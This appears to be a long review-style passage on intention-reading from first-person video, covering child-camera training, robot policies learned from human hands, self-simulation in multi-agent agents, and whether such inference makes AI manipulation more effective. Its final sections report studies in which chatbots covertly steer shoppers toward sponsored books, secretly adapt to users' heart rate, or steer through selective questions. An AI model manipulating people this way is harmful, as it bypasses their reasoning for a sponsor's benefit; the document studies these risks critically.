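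LaViLa and EgoVLP are small and old, but newer models still do worse on actions than on objects. The gap has narrowed, but GPT-6 Astra still scores lower for actions on EgoActionBench.

Hard negatives could in principle also teach a model about purposes, for example by making it choose between "takes the jar to make coffee" and "takes the jar to wipe the shelf". But someone has to know which is true, and most narrations record only that the wearer took the jar.

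### Learning from a child's camera

Children learn what actions and words mean from fairly little experience, and some researchers have tried training models on video of what children see. SAYCam contains 472 hours of video from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 2025 version of BabyView contains 863 hours from about 30 children.

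In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) come close to a fair comparison, but for language rather than intention. They trained two kinds of model, one to match pictures with words and the other to write captions, on each of four datasets of roughly equal size. They then tested the models on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from each model's own training data. Guessing would score 50%.

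| Training material | How well words fit the pictures (0 to 1) | Matching model (%) | Captioning model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.01 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Ego4D, with recorded speech | 0.02 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos from HowTo100M | 0.19 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Photographs with captions | 0.92 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

Models trained on first-person footage did little better than chance. The main reason seems to be that the accompanying speech doesn't reliably describe what the camera sees. A mother may ask her daughter about lunch while the girl looks at her shoes, whereas a caption describes its photograph. Lin and colleagues confirmed that this matters by pairing photographs with the wrong captions. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three quarters of the captions were mismatched, and to 48.8% when all of them were.

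These results don't show that first-person video is poor training data, because for Ego4D, Lin and colleagues used what people happened to say while filming, not the annotators' narrations. EgoVLP learned far more from Ego4D with the narrations. The success of egocentric training may depend heavily on annotators who explain what is going on, which a child doesn't have.

Children do have other people's behaviour to learn from. Lin and colleagues suggest that models could work out what speech refers to by following gaze and pointing. If a father looks at a cup and says "cup", a child who understands that he is attending to it can connect the word to the cup. A model would then need to read intentions in order to learn from such footage, and it might also learn to read them from the footage.

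Su and colleagues tested whether a model can learn how objects behave from a child's view. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and showed it pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The model passed if its predictions were further from what happened in the impossible video than in the possible one. Researchers use the same idea with babies when they measure whether a baby looks longer at a surprising event.

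The model got 50% right, the same as guessing. A different kind of model trained on SAYCam got 53%, a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of HowTo100M got 54%, and V-JEPA 2 got 52%. People got 96%. Because all the models scored close to chance and differed in size and hours of training video, the test can't show whether models learn more from first-person or third-person video. But V-JEPA 2's result suggests that training this architecture on far more video of the usual kind isn't enough for it to do well on this test.

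Su and colleagues suspect that video alone falls short because it leaves out action. A child turns her head or pushes a cup and sees what happens, while a model trained on her video gets only the images. They propose adding records of movement, such as the accelerometer data in BabyView. Their suspicion fits the cloth experiment, in which babies who practised seemed to benefit and babies who watched did not. But 472 hours of video is much less than a child sees, so more footage of the same kind might still help.

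Neither Lin and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested whether their models attribute goals to people. The toy-swapping experiment with babies would be a natural test, using the same measure of surprise. The moving shapes in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark look nothing like what a child's camera records, so film of real hands and toys would be a fairer test of a model trained on BabyView. The same film could also test an otherwise identical model trained on third-person video of the same homes.

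## What robots trained on first-person video learn about goals

A robot gets the feedback that a child's video leaves out, so it might learn something about goals that a model can't learn by watching. But most robot experiments measure how well the robot does a task, and a robot can copy what a person did without learning why.

### How a video of hands trains a robot

A robot's policy is the rule that determines its next movements from its camera images and, usually, an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster". The standard training data come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records images and movements. Collecting these data requires a robot, a control rig and a trained operator, whereas egocentric (first-person) video requires only a camera and a person doing ordinary tasks.

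Video of human hands contains no robot movements. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways developers get around this. One is to treat the hand's motion as the movement the robot should make. Software tracks the wrist and fingers and converts their positions into movements for the robot. A thumb and index finger, for example, can stand in for the two jaws of a gripper. The other is to have the model predict how the scene will change. It sees a hand beside a cup and must predict a later view in which the hand has lifted the cup. This doesn't require measuring the hand's motion.

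Two kinds of model learn from these signals. A vision-language-action model is a model already trained on images and text, with an added part that outputs movements. A world-action model predicts future video and movements together, and developers often build it from a video generator. Developers usually finish training both kinds on a smaller amount of data from the robot itself, because human and robot arms move differently.

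### Human video compared with robot data

*HumanScale* makes the most careful large-scale comparison. The researchers pretrained copies of one world-action model on either egocentric video or robot data, then trained every copy on the same 1,500 demonstrations of 15 robot tasks. They measured the error in each copy's predicted movements on those tasks and on 25 others it hadn't been trained on. The figures below for no pretraining are calculated from percentages in the paper.

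| Pretraining | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None on human or robot activity | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| Robot data, 5,000 hours | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| Egocentric video, 100 hours | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| Egocentric video, 5,000 hours | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Pretraining on egocentric video and on robot data worked almost equally well for practised tasks. On new tasks, 100 hours of egocentric video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data, which was barely better than no pretraining.

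People also get more done in an hour than a teleoperated robot. The 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. But at that rate, the 5,000 hours of robot data would contain about 400,000, so a shortage of examples can't explain why the robot data produced worse results than 100 hours of human video. The researchers credit the variety of the human footage, since most of the robot data came from a limited set of laboratory tasks.

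The abstract of *HumanScale* also reports that egocentric pretraining raised success rates on a real robot by 52.5 and 90 percentage points. These gains are relative to a model with no pretraining, which succeeded in 40% of trials with familiar objects and 0% with new ones, while the egocentric model succeeded in 92.5% and 90%. The paper reports no real-robot trials for the model pretrained on robot data, so its only evidence that human video works better than robot data is lower prediction error.

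*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, did compare the two on a real robot. It trained the same policy to put bread on a plate using either 30 minutes of human video or 30 minutes of teleoperation. The policy succeeded 95% of the time with the video and 65% with the teleoperation. Each demonstration took about 40 seconds on video and 60 by teleoperation, so the video would have contained roughly 45 demonstrations and the teleoperation 30. Human video was the better use of half an hour, but each video demonstration may not have taught the policy more than a teleoperated one.

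Deng and Zhou asked a similar question about cost when they introduced HumanNet. They trained one version of a vision-language model on 1,000 hours of HumanNet's egocentric video and another on 100 hours of robot data, then gave both the same 34 hours of further robot training. The version trained on video had about the same prediction error as the other, and slightly lower error on several groups of tasks. This suggests that a developer who can get ten hours of video for the price of one hour of robot data loses nothing by choosing the video, at least by this measure. It doesn't show that an hour of video is as useful as an hour of robot data, because the first version was trained on ten times as many hours.

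### What more video improves

Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and varied only the human data, from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. In simulated kitchens, the success rate of the vision-language-action model rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with the full human data, and that of the world-action model rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. These gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes in 240 trials. Either gain alone could be due to chance, but errors in predicting where the wrist would go also fell by 10–20%.

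The models did not consistently get better at predicting how the wrist would turn or what the fingertips would do. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in hand tracking hide such small movements, and that human and robot fingers must adjust differently when they touch an object. The extra video mostly taught the models where to put a hand. In the kitchen, that might be enough to predict that a hand will go to the jar, but not whether it will lift the jar or unscrew the lid.

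*Ego Guidance* (2026) tests video without any hand-position data. Its model has a shared core with two attachments. One outputs movements and learns only from robot data. The other learns from both robot data and egocentric video to predict a compressed description of what the camera will show about half a second later. The developers remove the second attachment before the robot runs, so the video can help only by improving the core.

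The developers trained versions of the model with 0 to 1,500 hours of first-person video. More video hardly changed success on simulated tasks under familiar conditions, but it steadily raised success when the lighting, background or layout was different. The robot did worse with unfiltered Ego4D footage added than with robot data alone, but better when the developers added only clips with a steady camera and a visible hand, about a quarter of the total.

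On a real robot, the model succeeded in 20 of 50 trials, while π0.5, a leading model trained on large-scale robot data, succeeded in 22. The model was competitive, but the trials didn't include a version trained without egocentric video, so they don't show that the video was the reason.

The evidence is mixed on whether more varied footage improves training. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of egocentric datasets with a similar amount of footage from one dataset, errors in predicting wrist position were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. *Ego Guidance*, however, found no consistent benefit from more varied scenes, objects or interactions when the number of clips was fixed at 200,000, and the most varied set of objects gave worse results. Both findings could be right, because the mixture also included different cameras and hand-tracking methods. The 200,000 clips all came from one collection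 covering 8,000 tasks, which may already have been varied enough.

### Copying a movement or reaching a goal

Suppose a woman wearing a head camera fills a cup that stands 40 centimetres from the left edge of a table. From her video, one robot learns to carry the jug to the 40-centimetre mark and tilt it. Another learns where the spout has to be relative to the cup. As long as the cup stays in the same place, both robots fill it and nobody can tell them apart. If someone moves the cup to the 55-centimetre mark, the first robot pours water on the table, while the second still fills the cup because it has learned the goal instead of her movement.

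Neither robot has to represent the woman's mind. The second needs to represent a cup, a jug and the outcome, and a programmer could have given it all three without showing it a person. Representing her mind would matter if she made a mistake. If she wanted to give her guest water but picked up a jug of vinegar, a robot that reproduces the result of her action would serve vinegar too. To serve water, it would have to separate what she wanted from what she did, and for that it would need some account of what she believed.

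Wang and colleagues' robot is of the second kind. It learned each of four tasks from 30 minutes of video recorded with Aria glasses, with no robot data. In the task closest to the pouring example, one arm aims a spray head at a flower pot while the other opens the valve. The objects started in random places, and the robot succeeded in 95% of 40 trials.

Most of this came from how the robot's designers described the scene. The software records where each hand is relative to each object. Adding these relative positions to the raw video images raised the robot's success rate on this task from 7.5% to 85%. The designers had therefore built in the assumption that a movement is directed at an object, so the policy didn't have to learn it from the footage. The Bayesian model that solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark similarly came with assumptions about agents.

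The software also identifies and locates the objects only once, at the start of each trial. After that, it treats them as stationary unless the robot is holding them. If someone slid the pot aside while the robot was reaching, the robot would probably spray where the pot had been.

Tests with new objects and scenes provide partial evidence about goals. In two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues changed the background, the lighting or the objects, and the robot still succeeded 85–91% of the time. A robot that can put an unfamiliar cup on a coaster has done more than memorise one cup, but it may have become better at recognising cups without knowing what the task is for.

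Distracting objects can show how fragile a robot's understanding of a task is. The robot in *Ego Guidance* moved a cucumber between plates in nine of ten trials, but in only five when a carrot lay beside it. It handed over a flower in eight of ten trials, but in none when other flowers were nearby. π0.5 fell from nine to four on the cucumber task and from nine to three on the flower task. The goal was the same with or without the extra objects, so the robots' success depended partly on how the table looked.

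A more revealing test would change what the robot has to do to reach the same outcome. If the cup is already full, a robot that has learned the goal should leave it alone, and if the cup has a lid, the robot should take it off first. The key-and-barrier task in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark is a test of this kind.

In most of these studies, the robot is given its goal and doesn't have to work it out. For both *EgoStudy* and *Ego Guidance*, a language model described the action in each egocentric clip, and the description served as the instruction during training. In *EgoStudy*, errors were lower when each clip contained a complete action and when the description was detailed rather than just a verb and an object. When the robot is working, a person supplies the instruction. Wang and colleagues avoided instructions by training a separate policy for each task. Either way, the robot learns to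 plan for a given goal, as models do on EgoPlan.

### Where a person looks

The first filter in *Ego Guidance* removes clips in which the camera moves a lot. These clips may reveal the most about what the wearer wants. For example, a woman who bends down and turns her head under the counter is looking for something, though her hands may not have moved yet.

Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveScale*, treat the motion of a head camera as useful data. They write that the camera's path reflects "task-driven visual intent", because people move their heads to find things and to see around obstacles. They added a camera on a third arm to a robot with two working arms, and trained its policy to control all three. The model gets a few earlier views along with the current one, and during training it also estimates where the camera was for each of them, which helps it connect views from different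 positions.

Before learning the test tasks, the model trained on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot data, with the wearers' head movements as targets for the camera arm. The researchers then tested it on five tasks in which the object was hidden or hard to find, such as a bottle in a backpack. The model succeeded in 70% of trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 30% after the same training on those tasks. When the object was under a table, π0.5 sometimes stalled, while the new model looked down, found the object and picked it up.

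Only part of this gain can come from egocentric video, because the new model also had the earlier views and the estimates of camera position. When Zhou and colleagues left out the 1,000 hours of training and kept everything else, performance was lower overall, but the difference varied between tasks. On a task with a cooking pot, the extra training didn't change the success rate, though it helped the robot line up the lid. The 1,000 hours also included robot data, so it is unknown how much the human video contributed.

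The robot has learned to search as people do once it is told what to find. Inferring what someone else is searching for is the reverse problem, but the same policy might help solve it. Given a view and an instruction such as "find the coffee", the policy can indicate which head and hand movements are likely. It could therefore supply the factor Pr(A | B₁, G) in inverse planning, replacing hand-written rules or a language model. The robot would then be using simulation to interpret the woman's movements.

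### Reading others with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) tested this idea directly in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used simple software agents that learned by trial and error in small grid worlds, without video. Each agent had a hidden goal, and the agents couldn't communicate.

In one game, two agents share a grid with four coins in each of three colours, and each agent has its own secret colour. Both receive the same score at the end:

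score = (coins of the first agent's colour)² + (coins of the second agent's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Suppose the two agents collect three coins of the first agent's colour, two of the second agent's and two of the third colour. They score 9 + 4 − 4 = 9. If the last two coins had been the second agent's colour instead, they would have scored 9 + 16 = 25. So each agent benefits from working out the other's colour early.

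An agent's policy takes its own goal as an input, along with a guess at the other agent's goal. To make that guess, the agent runs the same policy from the other's position on the grid and looks for the goal that best explains the move it has just seen:

guess = the goal g that makes π(a | s, g) largest

Here π is the agent's own policy, a is the other agent's move, and s is the grid from the other agent's position. In effect, the agent estimates which goal would have led it to make that move. It adjusts the estimate ten times after each move and carries it forward to the next.

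The agents guessed the goal correctly in about 60–80% of games, choosing from three to five possible goals depending on the game. A guess counted only if it stayed right until the end. In the coin game, they picked up clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless third colour.

Raileanu and colleagues compared them with agents that had no model of the other player and with two kinds that learned to predict its next move. The move-predicting agents were right about half the time, but they collected as many useless coins as coins of the other player's colour. They could partly predict the other player's moves but could not use its goal to choose which coins to collect.

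The method also worked when agents competed. In a second game, two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients, and the agents that inferred goals won about 75–80% of games against the other kinds of agent.

The third game gives the best reason to think that an agent's own experience matters. One agent has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. An agent can use its own policy to interpret its partner only if it has learned both roles, because otherwise it has no experience of what a partner in the other role would do. The agents learned both roles, but their advantage was smaller than in the other games, partly because they needed more moves to identify the goal.

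The agents that did better used their own policy, but they were also the only ones that inferred an explicit goal, so their advantage may have come from having a goal to reason about rather than from simulation. A fairer comparison would include agents that infer an explicit goal using a separate model of the other player.

The games also suited the method. The agents were built alike, chose from the same short list of goals and could see the whole grid, so neither could be wrong about where anything was. They could be wrong only about each other's goals, and the method simplifies even that. When an agent runs its policy from the other's position, it fills in its own true goal, which the other agent could only guess. It therefore treats its partner as already knowing that goal. GPT-4V made a similar mistake in the household tests when it confused the facts with what a person believed.

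People and robots differ much more than these agents do. A robot that can't reach the top shelf might never consider that a woman is heading for that shelf, and its policy contains no taste for coffee or worry about disappointing a guest. *Machine Theory of Mind*, published the same year, describes a model that learns from scratch how different agents behave, without assuming they are like itself. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent uses its own thinking to simulate others when it has no evidence about them, and also learns by observing and interacting with them.

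Other recent work relaxes the assumption instead of dropping it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent represents another agent with the same structure it uses for itself, but predicts the other's actions with a separate component that draws on their past interactions. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) starts with an agent that has learned to collect food on a grid. It watches another agent head for one edge while a decoy wanders at random. The observer explains what it sees by adjusting its own learned policy, with a penalty for straying too far from it. After 35 rounds, it could do the other agent's task nearly as well as that agent, though it was never told which one to imitate. Kuhn and colleagues compared it only with random movement and with the other agent, so it isn't clear how much its experience of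 collecting food helped.

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed list of goals is another limitation. They also argue that the most useful description of an opponent's intention depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the next move, while in chess it has more to do with future positions. Their agent learns to combine predictions of the opponent's actions, what the opponent can see, the future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. It matched or outperformed earlier methods across several games. But an agent that represents others by how they affect its own rewards may not learn what they want, since the two can be quite different.

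## Whether better intention-reading makes manipulation more effective

Influencing a person may require less knowledge of her than helping her, which requires knowing what she wants. An advertiser, for example, only has to know what will make her buy.

Suppose a woman wearing smart glasses is walking home after a long shift. On Monday she told the assistant in her glasses that she wants to save money this week by eating at home. Now she yawns, slows down outside a bakery and looks at the buns for several seconds, and the assistant infers that she is tired and tempted. It could remind her of her plan and the soup in her fridge. It could tell her that a shop two streets away sells the same buns for half the price. Or it could show her a bakery's advertisement that it has held back all afternoon for the moment when she is least able to resist.

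The reminder is assistance, because it serves a goal she set herself. The tip about the other shop is persuasion, because it gives her a reason she can weigh, as long as the assistant doesn't hide that the shop is paying for the tip. The advertisement is manipulation, because it relies on her being too tired to weigh anything. The reminder also arrives when her resolve is weakest, so timing alone doesn't separate the two, but the reminder helps her carry out a decision she made while rested. This assumes that Monday's plan reflects her real preference, which footage can't establish.

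Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion from manipulation in a similar way. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves a person free to reject them. Manipulation bypasses her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They treat the attempt as a harm in itself, even if she walks past the bakery. A harmful outcome follows only if the attempt works and leaves her worse off. Manipulating one person into buying a bun does little harm, but a company could do the same to millions of people.

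Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much people changed their minds, which doesn't show whether good arguments or manipulation changed them. In nine studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people.

The argument that first-person data will make manipulation more effective rests on three claims:

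1. First-person data reveals goals and states of mind that text doesn't.
2. Knowing them makes influence more effective.
3. Someone has an incentive to use them this way.

The evidence is weakest for the claim about effectiveness.

### What glasses add to text

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) argues that an assistant in a pair of glasses could learn much more about a person than it could from what they choose to write, because it sees and hears what the wearer does as it happens. Rosenberg points to a fictional short film in which virtual waiters read a family's faces to sell each of them more food, but reports no experiment. Parts of the technology do exist. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) cites a system that recognises emotions from images of a single eye, and Meta's newest Aria glasses have a pulse sensor.

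It is less clear how much such signals reveal. Gaze data only modestly improved most models' answers to questions about a wearer's reasons. In WAGIBench, speech was the most useful addition to the video, and a text chatbot can get much of the same information by asking. A fast pulse can also have many causes. The woman may want a bun, or she may have just walked up a hill.

Lasting preferences are even harder to infer from footage, but an advertiser may not need to know them. A bakery can profit from knowing that someone is tempted now, even if nobody can tell whether that person will later regret the purchase.

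### Persuasion without theory of mind

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a persuader gains from knowing what is in someone's mind. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them.

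In one game, the target starts out favouring proposal C and the persuader wants it to choose A. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and increases trust, the target will choose B. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing two of the four missing facts but loses by revealing all four.

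Guessing therefore rarely works. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with this probability:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both losing facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both winning facts then come up. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other half, the persuader had to ask for this information or work it out. The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

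They also used three kinds of target. The first was a program that accepted every claim as true and answered questions truthfully, but volunteered no information and was unaffected by rhetoric. The second was people playing a role with assigned values, and the third was people acting on their own values.

| Target | Persuader | Success with information hidden (%) | Success with information revealed (%) |
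|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| Program | People | 29 | 22 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34 | 35 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43 | 94 |
| People with their own values | People | 37 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's knowledge and values. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). But when it could see what the target knew and valued, it was far better than people at working out which facts to reveal.

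Human targets were much easier for o3. When the targets had assigned values and the information was hidden, o3 won 51% of games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that if the program had made the choice after the same conversations, o3 would have won 2%. o3 must have persuaded people in ways that didn't depend on revealing the right facts.

Several explanations are possible. People sometimes volunteered what they wanted, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two options seemed equally good, or been impressed by the sheer number of facts. In one conversation, o3 seemed to try to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. But being easier to persuade didn't necessarily hurt people. In the role-playing games, 19% of their choices were better for them than the program's would have been, and none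 were worse.

Persuasion can therefore work without theory of mind, at least of the kind needed to plan what to ask and what to reveal. The failure against the program is weaker evidence that o3 lacks this ability altogether, because o3 may have planned badly over several steps or been confused by a partner that volunteered nothing. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2025) had found the same pattern with the older o1-preview, which won 78% of games when the information was revealed but wasn't reliably above chance when it was hidden. Models have improved a great deal since then, and one that has learned to ask the right questions could do much better.

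### Could glasses supply what was revealed?

If a sensing device turned the hidden games into revealed ones, o3's success against the perfectly rational program would rise by 59 percentage points. The gains are less certain with human targets, such as people who see an advertisement for buns.

The gain was 15 percentage points for people with assigned values, which could be chance, and 51 points for people with their own values. The 51-point gain comes from only 41 games. The model won 10 of 23 with the information hidden and 17 of 18 with it revealed. The researchers had also excluded 224 of the 422 games they started because the target's first choice didn't match the values they had given in a survey. This left the people whose stated values best predicted their choices, and knowing those values should help most with such people. With looser exclusions, the gain was no longer statistically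 significant.

The persuaders also had better information than glasses could provide. What they were told about the program was complete and correct, and what they were told about people with their own values came from those people's survey answers. With footage, they could only guess at a target's values. Suppose a target as strict as the program wore the glasses, and o3 had to guess how she felt about each of the three things at stake. If each guess were right 60% of the time, all three would be right in only 22% of games. If o3 won 65% of those games and 6% of the others, it would win 19% overall. If each guess were right 90% of the time, it would win 49%. These figures are rough, since a partly correct guess might sometimes be enough, but they show that o3's success would depend heavily on how accurate its guesses were.

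Glasses might be better at supplying the other half of the revealed information, what the target knows, because a first-person record shows what she has and hasn't seen. If she has never walked down the street where another shop sells cheaper buns, an assistant working for the bakery in front of her can safely leave that shop out.

### How much personal information adds

Far larger experiments have compared AI persuaders with and without personal information, and most have found small effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 people in the UK. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were trained on data that also included details such as age and party. On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point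 scale, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

Telling a model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A dishonest persuader may therefore gain more by inventing convincing facts than by studying the listener.

Tailoring can even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts recommended. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, making the same points to everyone. With some people it drew analogies from their work or hobbies, with some it was warm and full of praise, and with some it did both.

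The plain version persuaded people most. Adding either tailoring or warmth made it less persuasive, and adding both only restored it to about the plain version's level. In every version, most people who had approved the budget changed their minds. The tailoring was obvious, though, because the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background. Less obvious tailoring might have worked better.

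Mistakes about the listener can also make persuasion less effective. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave people a ten-cent bonus and showed them charity appeals written for their own age, sex, politics and religiosity, for a different profile, or for a general audience. In one experiment, appeals written for the right profile raised no more than general ones, while those for the wrong profile raised less. In the other, appeals for the right profile raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general ones. If data from glasses leads to a wrong profile of the wearer, an advertiser who relies on it could persuade her less effectively than one who knows nothing about her.

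Most of these conversations lasted minutes, but an assistant would be with its wearer for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships five days in a row. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user based on a survey, and some had neither. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and personalisation made no difference to this.

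Personalisation didn't make people accept more of the impossible suggestions in a final task either. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance. The rate at which they revealed personal details also seemed to grow faster, which would give a manipulative system more information to use later.

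The bakery case remains unsettled. These experiments used age, politics and hobbies, which a person could type into a form and which don't change during the day. Glasses could add information about what she feels at a particular moment, which the experiments didn't use.

### A chatbot with access to the pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told*, a small experiment by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each reply and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

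Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. The difference is much larger than in the personalisation experiments, and this set-up is the closest to the case of the tired woman outside the bakery.

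But the chatbot with the measurements also had different instructions, so the experiment can't show that the chatbot read anyone correctly. Its replies were more assertive, and about 68% contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the other chatbot's. A chatbot told to make more statements and ask fewer questions might have been just as persuasive without the measurements.

An earlier check makes it unlikely that the instructions alone changed the replies. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. But the adaptation may not have suited the person. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, accurate sensing wouldn't explain its persuasiveness.

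After the participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. How often they changed their minds did not clearly fall. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice may have affected both results. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Telling wearers that their glasses sense their pulse may make them think less of the assistant's arguments without making them much harder to influence.

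Together, the experiments show that AI can persuade people well while knowing little about them. Background information about a person usually makes it only slightly more persuasive. Knowing the person's momentary state may help more, but the evidence for that comes from 24 people and an old model.

### Who would pay for it

According to the University of Cambridge, its researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn said in 2024 that they expect an "intention economy" to grow out of the attention economy, in which websites sell advertisers a share of people's attention. AI assistants would infer what people are planning and sell this information to companies before those people had made up their minds. For example, an assistant might remember that someone felt overworked and offer to book a film they had talked about.

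Chaudhary and Penn say that this is still an aspiration of the industry and that it doesn't have to turn out badly. Their examples include OpenAI's request for data that expresses human intention, Apple's tools for predicting what someone might do in an app, and a Meta dataset for understanding intent. These examples show that companies want to know what users intend, but an assistant needs that information to be useful. They don't show that a company is selling the information or using it against anyone.

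A shopping experiment provides better evidence of an incentive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Accuracy at spotting promoted books (%) |
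|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| First among a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7 | 9.5 |

A chatbot that can more than double a sponsor's share of choices is valuable to a company, and chatbots are expensive to run. Salvi and colleagues note that firms that once called advertising in chats a last resort are now trying it. The harm in this experiment was probably small, since the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. People who were persuaded were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The share who kept it was about five percentage points lower once they learned what the chatbot had been doing.

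These chatbots had no camera or pulse sensor, so the results show that companies have a reason to persuade people, but not that first-person data is worth paying for. If it adds as little to persuasion as knowing someone's age and politics does, a company might not bother to collect it. But glasses that help their wearers will collect much of it anyway, so even a small improvement could be profitable. Rosenberg's warning depends on whether the makers of glasses earn their money from advertising, because a company that earns it from subscriptions has less reason to exploit its customers' weak moments.

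A company can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about the features on which a sponsored product does well. The customer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best fits her answers, though she might care more about something it never asked about. In simulations without human customers, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions did.

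Here, a better understanding of what she wants could protect her. If an assistant asks whether she would like something warm and sweet, but not whether she is still saving money, it will send her into the bakery. An honest assistant that remembered Monday's conversation would take the price into account without asking.

Strangers as well as companies may be interested in this technology. User studies such as *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering Attacks* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) have examined the use of glasses paired with language models to win a stranger's trust.

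### What the same inference can do for the wearer

An assistant that understands its wearer's goals makes fewer mistakes about what she wants. That can save her time, as it did for the students in the MindZero study.

The benefit could be greater for people with disabilities. A blind man who holds up two tins and asks "Which one?" may want the tomatoes for his sauce or the tin that expires first. An assistant that has followed his cooking can give a short, useful answer instead of reading out both labels. Someone who finds it hard to speak or type could use fewer words if the assistant can work out the rest from her gaze and hands. EgoVITA's gains on EgoBlind suggest that learning to anticipate what happens next improves this kind of help. The survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) adds that users must remain in control of such glasses, which matters especially to someone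 who can't easily check what the assistant tells him.

An assistant that reads intentions could also help people notice when others are manipulating them. People need this help, because only 15% of people reported any bias when the shopping chatbots covertly tried to persuade them. An assistant that can infer what its wearer is looking for could point out that a salesman keeps avoiding her question about the price, or that another chatbot has left out every cheap option.

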